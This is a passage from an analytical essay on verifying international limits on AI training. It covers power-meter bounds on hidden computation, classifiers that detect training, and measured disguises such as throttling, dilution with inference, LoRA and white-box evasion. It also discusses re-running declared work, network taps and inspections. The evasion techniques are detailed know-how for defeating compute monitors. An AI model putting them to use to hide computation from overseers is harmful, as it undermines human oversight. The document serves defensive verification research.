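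The energy readings are also uncertain. Kimpson and colleagues took them from a counter on the chip, which they trusted because they were running the experiment themselves. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) reports that the chip's power sensor covers only 25 per cent of the running time, and Nvidia's documentation does not specify whether the energy counter has the same gap. Any gap should matter less in the main measurements, which repeated identical operations for about 1.5 seconds at a time. A real verifier would use an external meter, and losses in the power supply and cooling equipment would add to the uncertainty about overhead.

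### Hiding work in practice

The figure of 1.16 machines is an upper bound. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as the measurements allow. It may be impossible for a real program to achieve all three at once.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested how much computation they could hide in practice, using pairs of ten-second runs on another A100. The honest run did its declared work on data that took a lot of energy to process, then left the chip idle. The cheating run did the same number of declared operations on data that took less energy, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit operations. It succeeded if its total energy was no more than three standard deviations above the honest run's average.

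| Declared work, share of capacity | Hidden work that passed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 machines |
| 15% | 0.29 machines |
| 21.6% | 0.41 machines |

When declared work took up 10 per cent of capacity, the honest runs used an average of 1,291 joules and the cheating runs 1,279. At 21.6 per cent, the cheating run only just passed, so this program could hide at most about 0.41 machines' worth of computation.

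The formula gives an upper bound of 0.72 machines at 21.6 per cent. The honest run used less energy per operation than the formula assumes, 1.84 picojoules instead of 2.19, partly because the chip reached its power limit. Less energy was therefore available for hidden work. The programs also ran slower than the chip's published peak. Above about 24 per cent, the declared and hidden work no longer fitted into ten seconds, so the experiment could not approach the 42 per cent at which the upper bound is highest.

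The most computation an operator could hide from this verifier is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 machines' worth. A better-designed program could raise the lower figure, and a closer study of what an A100 can do at once could reduce the upper one.

The 0.41 machines' worth of hidden computation included no useful training. Each hidden operation took 0.54 picojoules, close to what Kimpson and colleagues measured for multiplying zeros. In a separate experiment, 8-bit operations in part of a real language model took at least 2.53 picojoules each. The same energy would have powered only about 0.09 machines' worth of this more realistic work.

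### What would reduce the bound

A verifier will usually have more information than the power reading alone. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how far this extra information, or assumptions about what the operator wants to run, would reduce the upper bound. Each row of the table includes the conditions in the rows above it.

| Added knowledge or assumption | Effect on the calculation | Upper bound |
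|---|---|---|
| The declared work used its declared number format | Declared operations take 1.10–2.19 pJ | 1.16 machines |
| The verifier knows the clock speed and memory use | Not calculated | – |
| The verifier repeats the declared work on its own chips | The range shrinks to about 0.05 pJ | 0.34 machines |
| Hidden work resembles the measured part of a language model | Hidden operations take at least 2.53 pJ, not 0.51 | 0.071 machines |
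| The chip was never cold during the period | Uncertainty about overhead falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 machines |

By repeating the declared work, the verifier could measure its energy use with the actual data, so the operator could no longer claim that data which took little energy to process had taken a lot. The verifier would need access to the code and inputs, and chips that behave like the operator's. Measurements on three more A100s agreed with the first to within 2 or 3 per cent, so the calculation assumes a difference of 0.05 picojoules. Kimpson and colleagues did not test other chip models or other cooling. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, the bound would be about 0.54 machines instead of 0.34.

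The next reduction, to 0.071 machines, comes from an assumption about the hidden work, not from the verifier's measurements. Because multiplying zeros achieves nothing, Kimpson and colleagues instead used one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, processing real text with 8-bit numbers. They tried two versions, and the more energy-efficient one used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation.

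They do not claim that all useful work takes this much energy, and their own figures suggest that some takes less. A 16-bit matrix multiplication used at most 2.19 picojoules per operation, even with the most demanding data, and large training runs consist mostly of such multiplications. Using 2.19 picojoules and 16-bit speed in the formula gives about 0.08 machines. The bound is still low, but the third decimal place in 0.071 and 0.059 means little.

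The last assumption is easier to accept, because a chip that has just done declared work can't have the low overhead of a cold one. Still, uncertainty about overhead accounts for about 70 per cent of the final bound of 0.059. A trusted sensor that measured overhead directly would reduce the bound to 0.030, but the verifier would have to install it on site.

### The number format of hidden training

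Kimpson and colleagues also consider a verifier who assumes that hidden training uses 16-bit numbers. They justify this assumption by arguing that nobody could train a leading model from scratch with 8-bit integers. It reduces the bound from 1.16 to 0.66 machines, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier can also repeat the declared work under the conditions in the table.

This may be reasonable for an A100, which has no circuits for the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that newer Nvidia chips support, but it is less safe for the newer chips. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes 8-bit floating-point training as popular. It also reports training a model with billions of weights on trillions of tokens in a 4-bit format, with accuracy comparable to 8-bit training. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) studied medium-sized models and left open whether its conclusions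 hold for larger production runs.

On such a chip, an operator could declare 16-bit inference but train in a faster format, so γ would be well above 1. The hidden operations would probably also use less energy each. Nobody has published the measurements needed to calculate the bound for these chips.

### Finding out the clock speed

The most important obstacle is learning the clock speed and memory use, the row without a figure. All the lower bounds in the table depend on this knowledge. A verifier who repeats the declared work measures its energy at one clock speed, but the operator may have used a different clock speed and voltage, which could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that this verifier could not reduce the bound below about one machine, so repeating the work would gain almost nothing.

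Three proposed methods could reveal or fix the clock speed. The chip could report it in a signed message, the facility could lock all its chips to an agreed speed, or an external antenna could detect it. None of these is ready to deploy. A signed message needs a protected route from the sensor to the point where the reading is signed, which telemetry classifiers also lack. An operator who controls the machines could undo a lock made in software.

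The verifier might be able to measure the clock speed with an antenna instead of relying on the operator's hardware, because a circuit radiates at the frequency at which it switches. It could then look up the corresponding voltage. Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe would not work for this, since it responds only up to 30 megahertz and an A100 runs at up to 1,410 megahertz. The operator might object to a suitable antenna, because it would also pick up the kind of radio emissions that Xiao and colleagues used to reconstruct model architectures.

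### From one chip to a facility

Kimpson and colleagues calculate the bound for one chip but do not extend it to a facility, where an operator can choose how to divide the declared work among many chips. They leave open how to account for that choice.

Multiplying the single-chip figures by 10,000 A100s gives a rough idea of what they might mean for a treaty. With 0.059 machines of hidden work on each chip, the facility would reach 10²⁴ hidden operations in about 63 days. With 0.34 machines it would take 11 days, and with 1.16 about 3 days. Even at 0.059, it would pass the draft treaty's lower threshold of 10²² in about 15 hours.

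A real training run would take longer. These figures count every operation the chips execute, but training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, and the repeats don't train the model any further. The chips would also spend time and energy exchanging gradients.

Watching for longer helps a classifier but does not tighten this bound. It averages out random meter errors, but the amount of work that could be hidden grows in proportion to the time, so a bound of 0.34 machines stays the same after a year.

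The calculation uses only total energy and ignores how power changes over time. Kimpson and colleagues expect that including those changes would tighten the bound, because a real chip can't change its speed or power draw arbitrarily and an operator might have to follow a declared schedule. They have not calculated by how much. The changes also show the training cadence, which can reveal that a hidden run exists even when total energy gives little idea of its size.

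## Whether a state could defeat the classifier

A verifier cannot use a power meter to measure how much computation a dishonest operator has hidden, so it has to recognize training by its pattern of power draw. A state that cheats will try to disguise that pattern. Rahman and Tajdari think the detector has the advantage because training needs so much energy. Scher and Thiergart think a state could afford whatever a disguise costs. That cost also depends on whether the state knows how the detector works.

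### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored". Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Training a model means updating its weights, and the program needs a backward pass to calculate the updates.
2. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference.
3. An operator can spread this energy over a longer time or train less, but it can't remove the difference.
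4. Either choice slows training so much that hiding a frontier run is not worth it.

The claim that training requires a backward pass is nearly right. Some methods estimate gradients from forward passes alone, but they usually need far more computation. Reinforcement learning is a more practical exception, because some chips may only generate answers and never run a backward pass.

The energy claim is harder to use because a meter measures joules, not tokens, so the verifier can't calculate energy per token unless it trusts the operator's token count. Even an honest count would not reliably distinguish training from inference, because inference for one user at a time can take more energy per token than training. An operator that served its users more efficiently than it declared could use the saved energy for training.

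Energy per operation also varies, as Kimpson and colleagues showed, so hidden work can pass as declared work that happened to use more energy.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier does not use average power to separate training from inference, but they speculate that energy will matter more as evaders learn to defeat the other features. For energy to matter more, the verifier would probably have to get a trusted count of the tokens served or repeat the declared work on its own chips.

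The last step of the argument, that hiding a frontier run would cost too much, is an economic claim, but the study did not measure how much its disguises slowed training. It cites measurements from Microsoft's data centres in which inference used less power than training, but nobody there was trying to make the two look alike.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, which is that hidden training needs energy and chip time that the operator has to get from somewhere. Testing gives better evidence on whether a classifier would detect that training. Across 14 kinds of single-chip disguise designed without inside knowledge, an average of 6.2 per cent of the disguised training escaped a classifier that had no examples of that kind. This is encouraging for defenders, but a state would choose the best disguise it could find rather than an average one.

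### The spoofing argument

Scher and Thiergart point out that training and inference both consist of basic arithmetic. A state that controls its chips can run any code on them, so it can change their power draw, network traffic and level of activity. If making training look like inference slowed it by about 20 per cent, a state could easily accept the delay. They therefore consider most coarse measurements "easily spoofable" unless inspectors also get temporary access to the code.

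Nobody had measured the cost of a disguise when they wrote this in 2024, and the 20 per cent was an example, not an estimate. Later studies did measure it, but they reported it in different ways. Some give the share of training speed lost, and others give the extra time or computation needed. A throughput penalty of p makes a run

1 ÷ (1 − p)

times as long, so a penalty of 20 per cent makes it 1.25 times as long.

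The table shows the measured overheads on this scale. The first four rows come from Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments on one H200, with a hardened classifier trained without examples of the disguise being tested. The other three come from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, which combines simulated power readings with overheads measured on one A100.

| Disguise | Length of the run (undisguised = 1) | Recordings that escaped |
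|---|---|---|
| Split optimizer update | 1.4–2.3 | None |
| Throttling | 1.6–1.7 | None |
| Dilution with inference | 1.9–2.3 | At most 1% |
| Diluted LoRA | 1.5–3.3 | 12–52%, or at most 2% with the added rule |
| Random pauses | 2.6 | 24% |
| Varied work per update, weaker form | 3.7 | 55% |
| Varied work per update, strongest form | 1.9 | 73% |

Every disguise added an overhead of more than 20 per cent. Splitting updates added the least, but the classifier caught every split update even before hardening. A larger overhead did not always improve evasion. When the simulated operator used longer random pauses, which made training 4.75 times as long, only 12 per cent of the recordings escaped detection, half as many as with the shorter pauses.

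So 20 per cent looks too low for these detectors. But the most successful disguise in the table makes a run less than twice as long, and nobody searched systematically for one that adds less time.

Disguising training could also slow it by a quite different amount in a real facility. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, splitting the optimizer update cut training speed by 56 and 55 per cent on models with 4 and 8 billion weights, but by 34 and 28 per cent on models with 14 and 21 billion. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the results give some reason to worry that disguises would slow training less on the much larger models a treaty would cover.

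Dilution may also waste less of a real operator's chip time than these figures suggest. In the experiments, the inference mixed in with training was only a decoy. A company or state with customers could serve their requests instead. Hidden training would still take longer, but the operator would lose little else.

On the other hand, diluted LoRA, the disguise that both single-chip classifiers handled worst, is a poor way to train a new frontier model from scratch, because developers normally use LoRA to adapt existing models. A state could still use it to break the draft treaty's limit on further training of older models.

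### Whether a state would pay

A training run that reaches the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 12 days on a thousand H100s. It would take 17 days at a penalty of 28.1 per cent and 39 days at 69.3 per cent. The operator could instead keep to 12 days by using about 1,400 chips at the lower penalty or 3,300 at the higher one. A company might decide that this was too expensive, but a government that thought its security depended on the result probably would not.

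Scher and Thiergart argue elsewhere in their report that verifiers should expect some adversaries to spend more than a model's original training cost if they can do it secretly. They are discussing states that remove agreed safeguards from a model, but the motive is similar. Doubling the training budget would pay for a run twice as long, which is enough for the strongest disguise in the table.

Their proposal to limit network speeds between groups of chips indicates what they would consider a real deterrent. They want the limits to make large training runs about 100 times slower, so the 12-day run would take more than three years. None of the measured disguises slows training nearly that much.

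Delay matters more if rivals are racing. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold each year, an operator whose disguise multiplied the chip time for training by 3.3 would be about 13 months behind a rival that trained openly with the same chips. With a factor of 1.4, it would be less than four months behind. But if the treaty is working, no rival is training openly, so a state that cheats alone can take 39 days instead of 12 to train a model and still be the only one that has it.

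The same penalty seems more likely to deter runs far above a treaty's threshold than runs just over it, because it adds more time to a longer run. With a penalty of 69.3 per cent, a training run that would normally take six months would take about 20. During that time, staff could reveal the run, inspectors could visit and the detector would keep collecting readings.

### If the state knows the detector

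An operator who has a copy of the detector can test disguises in private until one works. Under a treaty, operators would probably be in this position. Rival states would not want each other's sealed equipment in their data centres, because it might leak secrets or be designed to report false violations. Each state would insist on inspecting the detector, and would then know its alarm threshold and which features it uses.

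Rahman and Tajdari treat white-box evasion as an extreme case, calling it "a disaster scenario for governance" and comparing it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. That comparison makes sense for a cloud company monitoring its customers, since the company can keep its classifier secret, but less sense for two states that have agreed on a detector. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* makes the more cautious assumption that the operator knows everything about the detector and the meter except the random noise in the readings.

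If that is right, the most relevant results are those in which the evader knew how the classifier worked, such as the white-box program that escaped the telemetry classifier 94 per cent of the time.

A verifier might still be able to keep its detector secret if it can take the readings off site. It could then analyse them by any method it likes, and the operator would need to inspect only the sensor. But the operator might not let detailed readings leave, since they can reveal a model's architecture. If a sealed device analysed them on site instead, the operator would want to know how it worked. Keeping the detector secret therefore conflicts with keeping the operator's models secret. The conflict is probably milder for a slow meter that covers a whole facility, because its readings reveal less about any one model.

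Scher and Thiergart suggest a compromise for another kind of monitor, which would check the text going into and out of AI models. One country would build the monitor, and the other would run it without being able to see how it reached its decisions. The country running it would verify only that it could send out nothing but a short result, such as "permitted" or "not permitted".

A power detector could work the same way, but the operator could not tell whether its results were genuine. A rival could build it to raise an alarm whenever the rival wanted an excuse to inspect. The detector might not stay secret either, because the operator could learn about it by noticing which permitted workloads led to inspections, or its spies could steal a copy.

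A verifier could instead publish the method and keep only some random choices secret. Before each audit, it would randomly choose which chips to check, when to record them, where each recording starts and perhaps which of several detectors to use. This should help against disguises that depend on the detector's timing, as some of the white-box programs in the telemetry study did. It would not help against training that resembles inference in every recording, because the operator would not need to know which recordings the verifier had chosen.

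Choosing among several detectors helps only if they have different weaknesses. Suppose there are ten. A disguise that defeats all of them passes every audit. If it defeats only eight, its chance of passing ten audits, each using a detector drawn at random from the ten, is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

Different detectors could plausibly have different weaknesses, since two published classifiers disagreed about Kimpson's recordings. But adding detectors to the pool could also add false alarms, and nobody has tested whether the extra detection would justify them.

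A detector can still be useful when the operator knows everything about it, provided that every successful disguise requires a lot of extra computation. The best evidence for this so far is the simulated data-centre study, in which an operator that knew the detector needed 93 per cent more computation to hide most of its recordings. However, the study covered only 46 settings of eight disguises, plus one variation, so a determined operator might well find a disguise that requires less.

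### Whether watching for longer helps

A common reply to all this is that a weak detector is good enough, because a training run lasts for days and the operator has to be lucky every time. If a detector flags each recording with probability d, and its misses are independent, the chance of escaping n recordings in a row is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If each 30-second recording had a 42.6 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the telemetry classifier's result for white-box LoRA, the chance of escaping detection in 20 recordings would be about 1 in 66,000. Scher and Thiergart argue that their proposed text monitor could likewise work even if it missed most violations, because serious cheating would take many requests to the model and catching even one would have significant consequences.

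But recordings of the same run are not independent, because they share a program, a model and a disguise. Suppose that a share q of disguised runs is invisible to the detector, and that it flags each recording of the remaining runs with probability d. The chance that a run escapes is then

q + (1 − q)(1 − d)ⁿ

As n grows, the probability that a run escapes detection approaches q instead of zero. In the worst case, a detection rate of 42.6 per cent could mean that the detector flags every recording of 42.6 per cent of the runs and never flags the others. More than half of all runs would then escape, however long the verifier watched.

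In the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 13 per cent of the runs under the strongest disguise escaped detection for the whole day. If the misses had been independent, the chance of missing all 288 recordings in a day would have been less than 1 in 10³⁹. In 15 of the 200 runs, the tracker flagged no more than 2 per cent of the recordings, compared with 1 per cent during permitted work.

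Even 13 per cent may be too optimistic, because the simulation set each run's cadence at random. An operator with a copy of the detector could simulate many versions of a run and carry out only one that scored low, so the verifier would always face the runs that are hardest to detect.

False alarms accumulate too. If the detector flags 2 per cent of recordings during a run and 1 per cent of permitted recordings at the same facility, the verifier would expect about 69 flags over 12 days with the run and 35 without it. That difference would usually be large enough to detect if the recordings were independent and the verifier knew the false-alarm rate precisely. But if a change in customer traffic raised the false-alarm rate to 2 per cent, permitted work would also produce about 69 flags. The verifier would then need new reference recordings it could trust, because watching for longer would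 not separate the two cases.

Another practical problem with the researchers' sequential test is that its running product usually shrinks during permitted work. By the formula for the test's e-values, the product would typically be about 10⁻²⁴ after a day of such work. If a training run started then, the product would have to grow back from that value before the test could raise an alarm.

The simulations avoided this because each test began at the same time as the training. A real verifier won't know when training starts, so it would have to restart the test regularly, perhaps every day. Each restart has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a false alarm. With daily restarts at 100 facilities, there would be up to about 37 false alarms a year. Inspectors could probably handle that many, if permitted work kept resembling the reference.

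Long observation helps when a disguise is imperfect in every run. Against the weaker form of varied work, the tracker flagged only 8 to 20 per cent of the recordings in the harder runs, but the sequential test still caught every run within six hours. The detector can miss most recordings as long as it flags them noticeably more often than its false-alarm rate, whichever disguise the operator chooses.

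### What nobody has tested

No published experiment has tested an adversary much like a state. The white-box evader in the telemetry study wrote only 11 programs, and the facility study tested its well-informed operator only on simulated power readings. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest looking for ways to disguise training that keep the full flexibility of ordinary fine-tuning.

Custom low-level code is probably the most important omission. It could reduce the overhead of existing disguises and make new ones possible. States can hire people to write such code, and may not need many. Scher and Thiergart warn that verification methods designed for today's threats are unlikely to withstand highly capable AI systems. An operator could use such systems to search through far more disguises than researchers have written by hand.

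Scale could help either the verifier or the evading state. The data traffic between thousands of chips should make a training run harder to hide. But a large operator also has more freedom to divide the work among its chips, and real inference traffic is more varied than anything the detectors have classified so far.

A convincing test would need one team to build the detector and another to try to defeat it. The builders would set the alarm threshold using only permitted work and then leave the detector unchanged. The evaders would get a complete copy of it, skilled programmers and several months to look for ways to disguise training. They would then hide training on a real cluster of hundreds or thousands of chips that was also serving customers, without telling the builders when.

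The test should count whole runs rather than recordings. If the evaders made 30 independent attempts with their best disguise and the detector caught them all, the upper limit on the true escape rate, at 95 per cent confidence, would still be about 10 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 attempts, all of them caught. Most could be short, since a verifier would want to catch a run within the first day or two. Testing for false alarms would take longer, because showing that a facility produces fewer than one a month would require about three months of permitted work without any.

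The most useful result would be the least extra time or computation an operator needs to train an equally good model while reliably evading the detector. The evaders should measure this rather than tokens per second, because a disguise can reduce how much the model learns without reducing the number of tokens it processes. The detector would hardly deter a state that could evade it with 20 per cent more time or computation, but it would deter almost anyone if every working disguise made training 100 times slower.

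Another team could start running more white-box rounds on a single server now, because Rahman and Tajdari have published the code for their workloads and invited others to attack their classifier. Testing the facility meter will take longer. In October 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* planned to record real multi-chip training with an external meter, but the hardware had not yet been obtained.

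## What a classifier can contribute to a verification regime

No detector has yet passed a test of that kind, so a verifier should assume that a capable state could hide some training. How useful a detector is then depends on the decision the verifier has to make. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the day-long test caught 87 per cent of runs under the strongest disguise and raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work. Suppose a hidden run is under way on one monitored day in 1,000. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

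(0.001 × 0.87) ÷ (0.001 × 0.87 + 0.999 × 0.0015) ≈ 0.37

A classifier can help a verifier decide where to look, but a verdict on compliance requires other evidence. A 37 per cent chance of a hidden run is ample reason to send inspectors, but far too low to accuse a government of breaking a treaty. A day without an alarm lowers the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 7,700, but only if the operator has not deliberately chosen a run the detector misses.

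### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe where that evidence might come from. They consider agreements about AI projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they divide verification into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that declared models and outputs were produced as the operator claims, test whether they meet the agreed rules, account for all use of known data centres, and make sure there are no hidden ones. Six "layers" could each do all of this if fully built:

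- security features inside AI chips, which would record and sign what the chips ran;
- network taps, which copy data travelling between chips;
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, combined with re-running some of the declared work;
- programmes that let staff report violations safely;
- interviews with staff;
- intelligence gathering by states.

Several layers of verification are better than one because an operator has to defeat them all, and the attempt may expose the operator. Disguising a training run takes programmers, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted between 287 and 1,254 listed contributors for each of three leading models from 2023 and 2024, but they warn that this safeguard will weaken if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

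Baker and colleagues list workload classification among 15 supplementary methods, alongside satellite images and financial audits, rather than as one of the six layers. They consider these methods too limited to complete any of the four tasks or too easy to evade. One of the six layers does include power sensors, but the verifier uses them to check that the declared work explains all the time or energy the chips used.

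### Supplement or backbone

The main argument for treating classification as a supplement is that it reveals little. If an agreement requires a model to pass safety tests before release, an inspector who knows that a chip is training still cannot tell whether the operator ran the tests. Baker and colleagues add that developers increasingly train models on text that other models have generated, and generating that text is inference.

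The opposing proposal is to base an early-warning system on classification. Detailed records of every computation would be better evidence, but the equipment to collect them is not ready, and companies and states are already racing each other. Cloud companies already collect the telemetry that a classifier needs. An early-warning system also doesn't have to prove anything, because it could label some chips "possibly training" and inspectors would then investigate.

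Part of the disagreement is about which rules need verifying. Baker and colleagues accept that a ban on certain kinds of AI development would require less checking than rules on both development and use. The verifier could separate the chips used for development from the rest, perhaps with a classifier, and then examine only the development work in detail. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues mostly restricts development, so classification would matter more for it than for the broader agreements Baker and colleagues have in mind.

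Even so, a classifier is a poor main check against a hostile state. If inspectors ignore the chips it labels as inference, the state only needs to make its training pass as inference, and one white-box program escaped Rahman and Tajdari's classifier 94 per cent of the time. The proposal makes more sense for a cloud company, which can trust its own readings and keep its classifier secret from customers. Between rival states, the verifier would need at least one other check on the chips labelled as inference.

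### Re-running declared work

A verifier can check an operator's declarations by repeating some of the declared work. The operator stores its code, data and results, and the verifier reruns random samples on chips it trusts. For inference, it can rerun randomly chosen prompts and compare the answers. For training, it can start from one saved copy of the model and check whether the declared code and data produce the next saved copy. If 1 per cent of the declared answers were invented, rerunning 459 chosen at random would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one.

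A match shows that the declared work is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. The verifier therefore also has to account for the chips' time:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Suppose 10,000 H100s are busy for a week, which is 1.68 million chip-hours, and the verifier has confirmed 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations of declared work. Each chip can perform about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at its peak. At 50 per cent utilization, the declared work would take 1.35 million chip-hours. The remaining 330,000 would be enough for 5.9 × 10²³ hidden operations, so the facility could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ within two weeks. But an honest operator achieving only 40 per cent utilization would need the whole week for the declared work.

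The verifier has to assume that operators work efficiently, because otherwise a cheating operator could blame the missing hours on inefficiency. This assumption would cause false alarms about honest operators who are inefficient. Baker and colleagues suggest offering them technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, and also comparing the chips' physical signals with those expected from the declared work, much as Kimpson's signature check does. In this example, such a check could help establish whether the 330,000 unexplained hours were spent on slow declared work or something else.

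Repeating the work exactly is hard because rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and in some models an answer depends on which other requests the chip processes at the same time. Baker and colleagues identify six causes of such differences in inference but think an operator could remove each fairly easily, for example by recording random seeds and using whole-number arithmetic. Training is harder to repeat exactly, though in some experiments the natural variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

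An operator might also pad its declarations with unnecessary operations that never ran. The verifier would have to search the code for them, which is probably the hardest part of the method to make reliable.

### Network taps

A network tap copies some of the data that chips exchange, so the verifier can compare it with what the declared work should produce. This could expose reinforcement learning that is split between chips, because a tap could record the updated weights on their way back to the chips that generate answers.

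Choosing where to put the taps is difficult. Connections between individual chips carry around a terabyte a second and are proprietary, so Baker and colleagues expect that tapping them would mean redesigning hardware. Connections between servers are slower and more standardized, but taps there would miss traffic inside a server. Even at 100 gigabytes a second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, so it would have to record random samples. The operator might also have to share encryption keys with the secure equipment that analyses the data.

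Ulyssean and Amodo, which develop verification equipment, have built prototype taps. But nobody has solved the main analytical problem, which is to show from the recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code.

### Limits on traffic between chips

A simpler approach is to limit how much data chips can exchange, without inspecting the data. Servers training a model together must constantly share gradients, whereas servers running separate copies of a model for inference only need to receive prompts and return answers.

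The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a prototype of this approach in July 2026, in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026). Sarbakysh and Moskvin connected two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, by ordinary Ethernet. They fine-tuned two language models across the servers and ran inference on models that generate text, images and video. A small program on each server counted the data sent and received and reported the totals every 15 seconds.

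| Workload | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, averaged over five minutes | 2–3 GB a second |
| Text generation | About 10 KB a second |
| Image generation, at its peaks | About 700 KB a second |
| DiLoCo training, at its peaks | 150–200 MB a second |

Based on this evidence, Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a traffic limit of 1 megabyte a second. The only evasion method they tested was DiLoCo, which lets groups of chips train separately for long periods. When the groups exchanged data every 500 steps, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still far exceeded the limit and triggered the alarm.

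A hard limit slows the exchange of weights itself, so it can't be evaded in some of the ways an alarm can. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights has 16 gigabytes to exchange, which takes 4.4 hours at 1 megabyte a second. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, would need more than 15 days. If the chips exchange weights every 500 training steps, take 10 seconds per step, and wait for each exchange to finish, the smaller model takes about 4 times as long to train and the larger one about 270 times as long. The limit therefore hinders the large models that a treaty is mainly concerned with far more than small ones. Compressing the data or exchanging it less often would weaken the limit, and nobody knows how far developers could take either before training suffered.

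The right limit also depends on the service. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 modern chips serving DeepSeek-R1 would need about 1.4 megabytes a second just for text, which is above the prototype's limit. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds that limit, so the verifier would have to allow occasional large transfers and check what they contained.

The prototype ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". It shows that ordinary training and inference produce very different amounts of traffic on four chips, but it is weak evidence about what a determined state could do to evade detection.

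### Combining the tools

These tools would catch different failures of power classification, but they ask more of the operator than a power meter does.

| Tool | What the operator has to provide | Failures it could catch | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running work and accounting for chip time | Code, data, weights and stored results, for use in a secure cluster | Declared work that never ran; training that takes time from declared inference | Hidden work that fits within the error in utilization |
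| Network taps | Access to network connections, and perhaps encryption keys | Reinforcement learning split between chips; large runs with no visible cadence | Training inside a single tapped group of chips |
| Limits on traffic | A map of all connections, and control over the links between groups | Large runs hidden by throttling, varied work or power smoothing | LoRA; training inside a single group |

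LoRA is a particular concern because its small updates weaken both power classification and traffic limits. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test LoRA. Adding traffic limits to a power classifier helps little if both miss the same runs. Accounting for chip time complements the classifier better here, because LoRA training still uses chip time for forward and backward passes.

### After an alarm

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. When a finding is ambiguous, the agency often recounts all the material at the facility. This is slow and expensive, but it can establish whether anything is missing.

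Baker and colleagues suggest a similar series of steps for AI. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, as some arms-control treaties have done. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it would investigate the particular chips, facility or staff more closely. It could then ask for more intrusive access, including permission to inspect the code directly. In an emergency, it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

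An operator might explain a power alarm by saying that it was testing hardware or had just updated its software. The verifier could check this by re-running the work declared for that period and comparing the time and energy it needed with the readings, but only if the operator still has the data. To protect users' privacy, Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such data for perhaps a few days. Some disguised runs take a day of readings to detect, so the operator should have to keep the data for longer than that, and until any alarm is resolved. It should also commit to its records before it learns of an alarm, for example by giving the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of them, so that it can't invent an explanation afterwards.

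The agreement also has to settle what happens if the operator refuses to cooperate. In nuclear inspections, a refusal can itself count as evidence of a violation. Without a similar rule, a state could respond to every alarm by refusing access.

Frequent false alarms would make the classifier less useful, because inspectors who have dismissed hundreds of them will be inclined to dismiss the next alarm even if it is real. A cheating operator could exploit this by running training that triggers alarms resembling the usual false ones. Inspectors should therefore record a cause for every alarm they close and look for patterns among those they can't explain.

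### The inspection load at one site

Rahman and Tajdari measured a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent. At a site with 10,000 chips, all declared for inference, each chip would produce 2,880 thirty-second recordings a day. If inspectors had to respond to every flag from a classifier with that false-alarm rate, they would face about 881,000 a day even if nobody was cheating.

Suppose they respond only when a chip is flagged three times in a row. If the errors are independent, the number of false alarms falls to

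28.8 million × 0.0306³ ≈ 825 a day

At half an hour each, the false alarms would keep about 52 people busy full-time. Inspectors could reduce the work further by checking only 44 randomly chosen chips each day, which would leave about four false alarms, or two hours' work. If a hidden run used 1,000 of the chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, each day's sample would still have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

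Random sampling is much less effective for small runs. Sixteen chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²² operations in 12 days, just above the draft treaty's threshold for approval. Even with a new sample every day, the chance of sampling at least one of those chips during the run would be only 57 per cent, and the classifier would still have to identify the workload as training.

The errors may not be independent, either. If they all came from one popular inference program, about 306 chips would set off alarms all day. Inspectors should group such alarms by declared program, so that hundreds of thousands of flags lead to a single inquiry. But if they then set the classifier to ignore that program, the operator would have an obvious place to hide training. Inspectors would need to check the program another way, for example against recordings of approved work.

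A facility meter would create far less work for inspectors, with about three false alarms a day if they responded to single recordings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* combines the recordings, which reduces this to about one every 22 months. Because that estimate is based on a small number of simulated false alarms, the rate could plausibly be between one every 7 months and one every 5 years. Inspectors might use the facility meter for the first warning and the chip-level readings to find which chips are responsible. Random checks of individual chips would still be necessary, because a training run on a few chips would hardly affect the facility's power draw.

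### What could be installed, and when

Software that uses existing equipment is the quickest option. Cloud companies could start classifying their customers' telemetry now, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a software traffic monitor would take a couple of person-weeks to install. Both would help with voluntary commitments or domestic regulation, where the authorities have other ways to discover lies, but they wouldn't stop an operator willing to falsify its own reports.

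External meters need more preparation but can work with existing chips. A few electricity meters might be enough to measure a whole data centre, if they take readings fast enough. Measuring each chip separately is a much larger project. Baker and colleagues think it could require changing server designs and manufacturing millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

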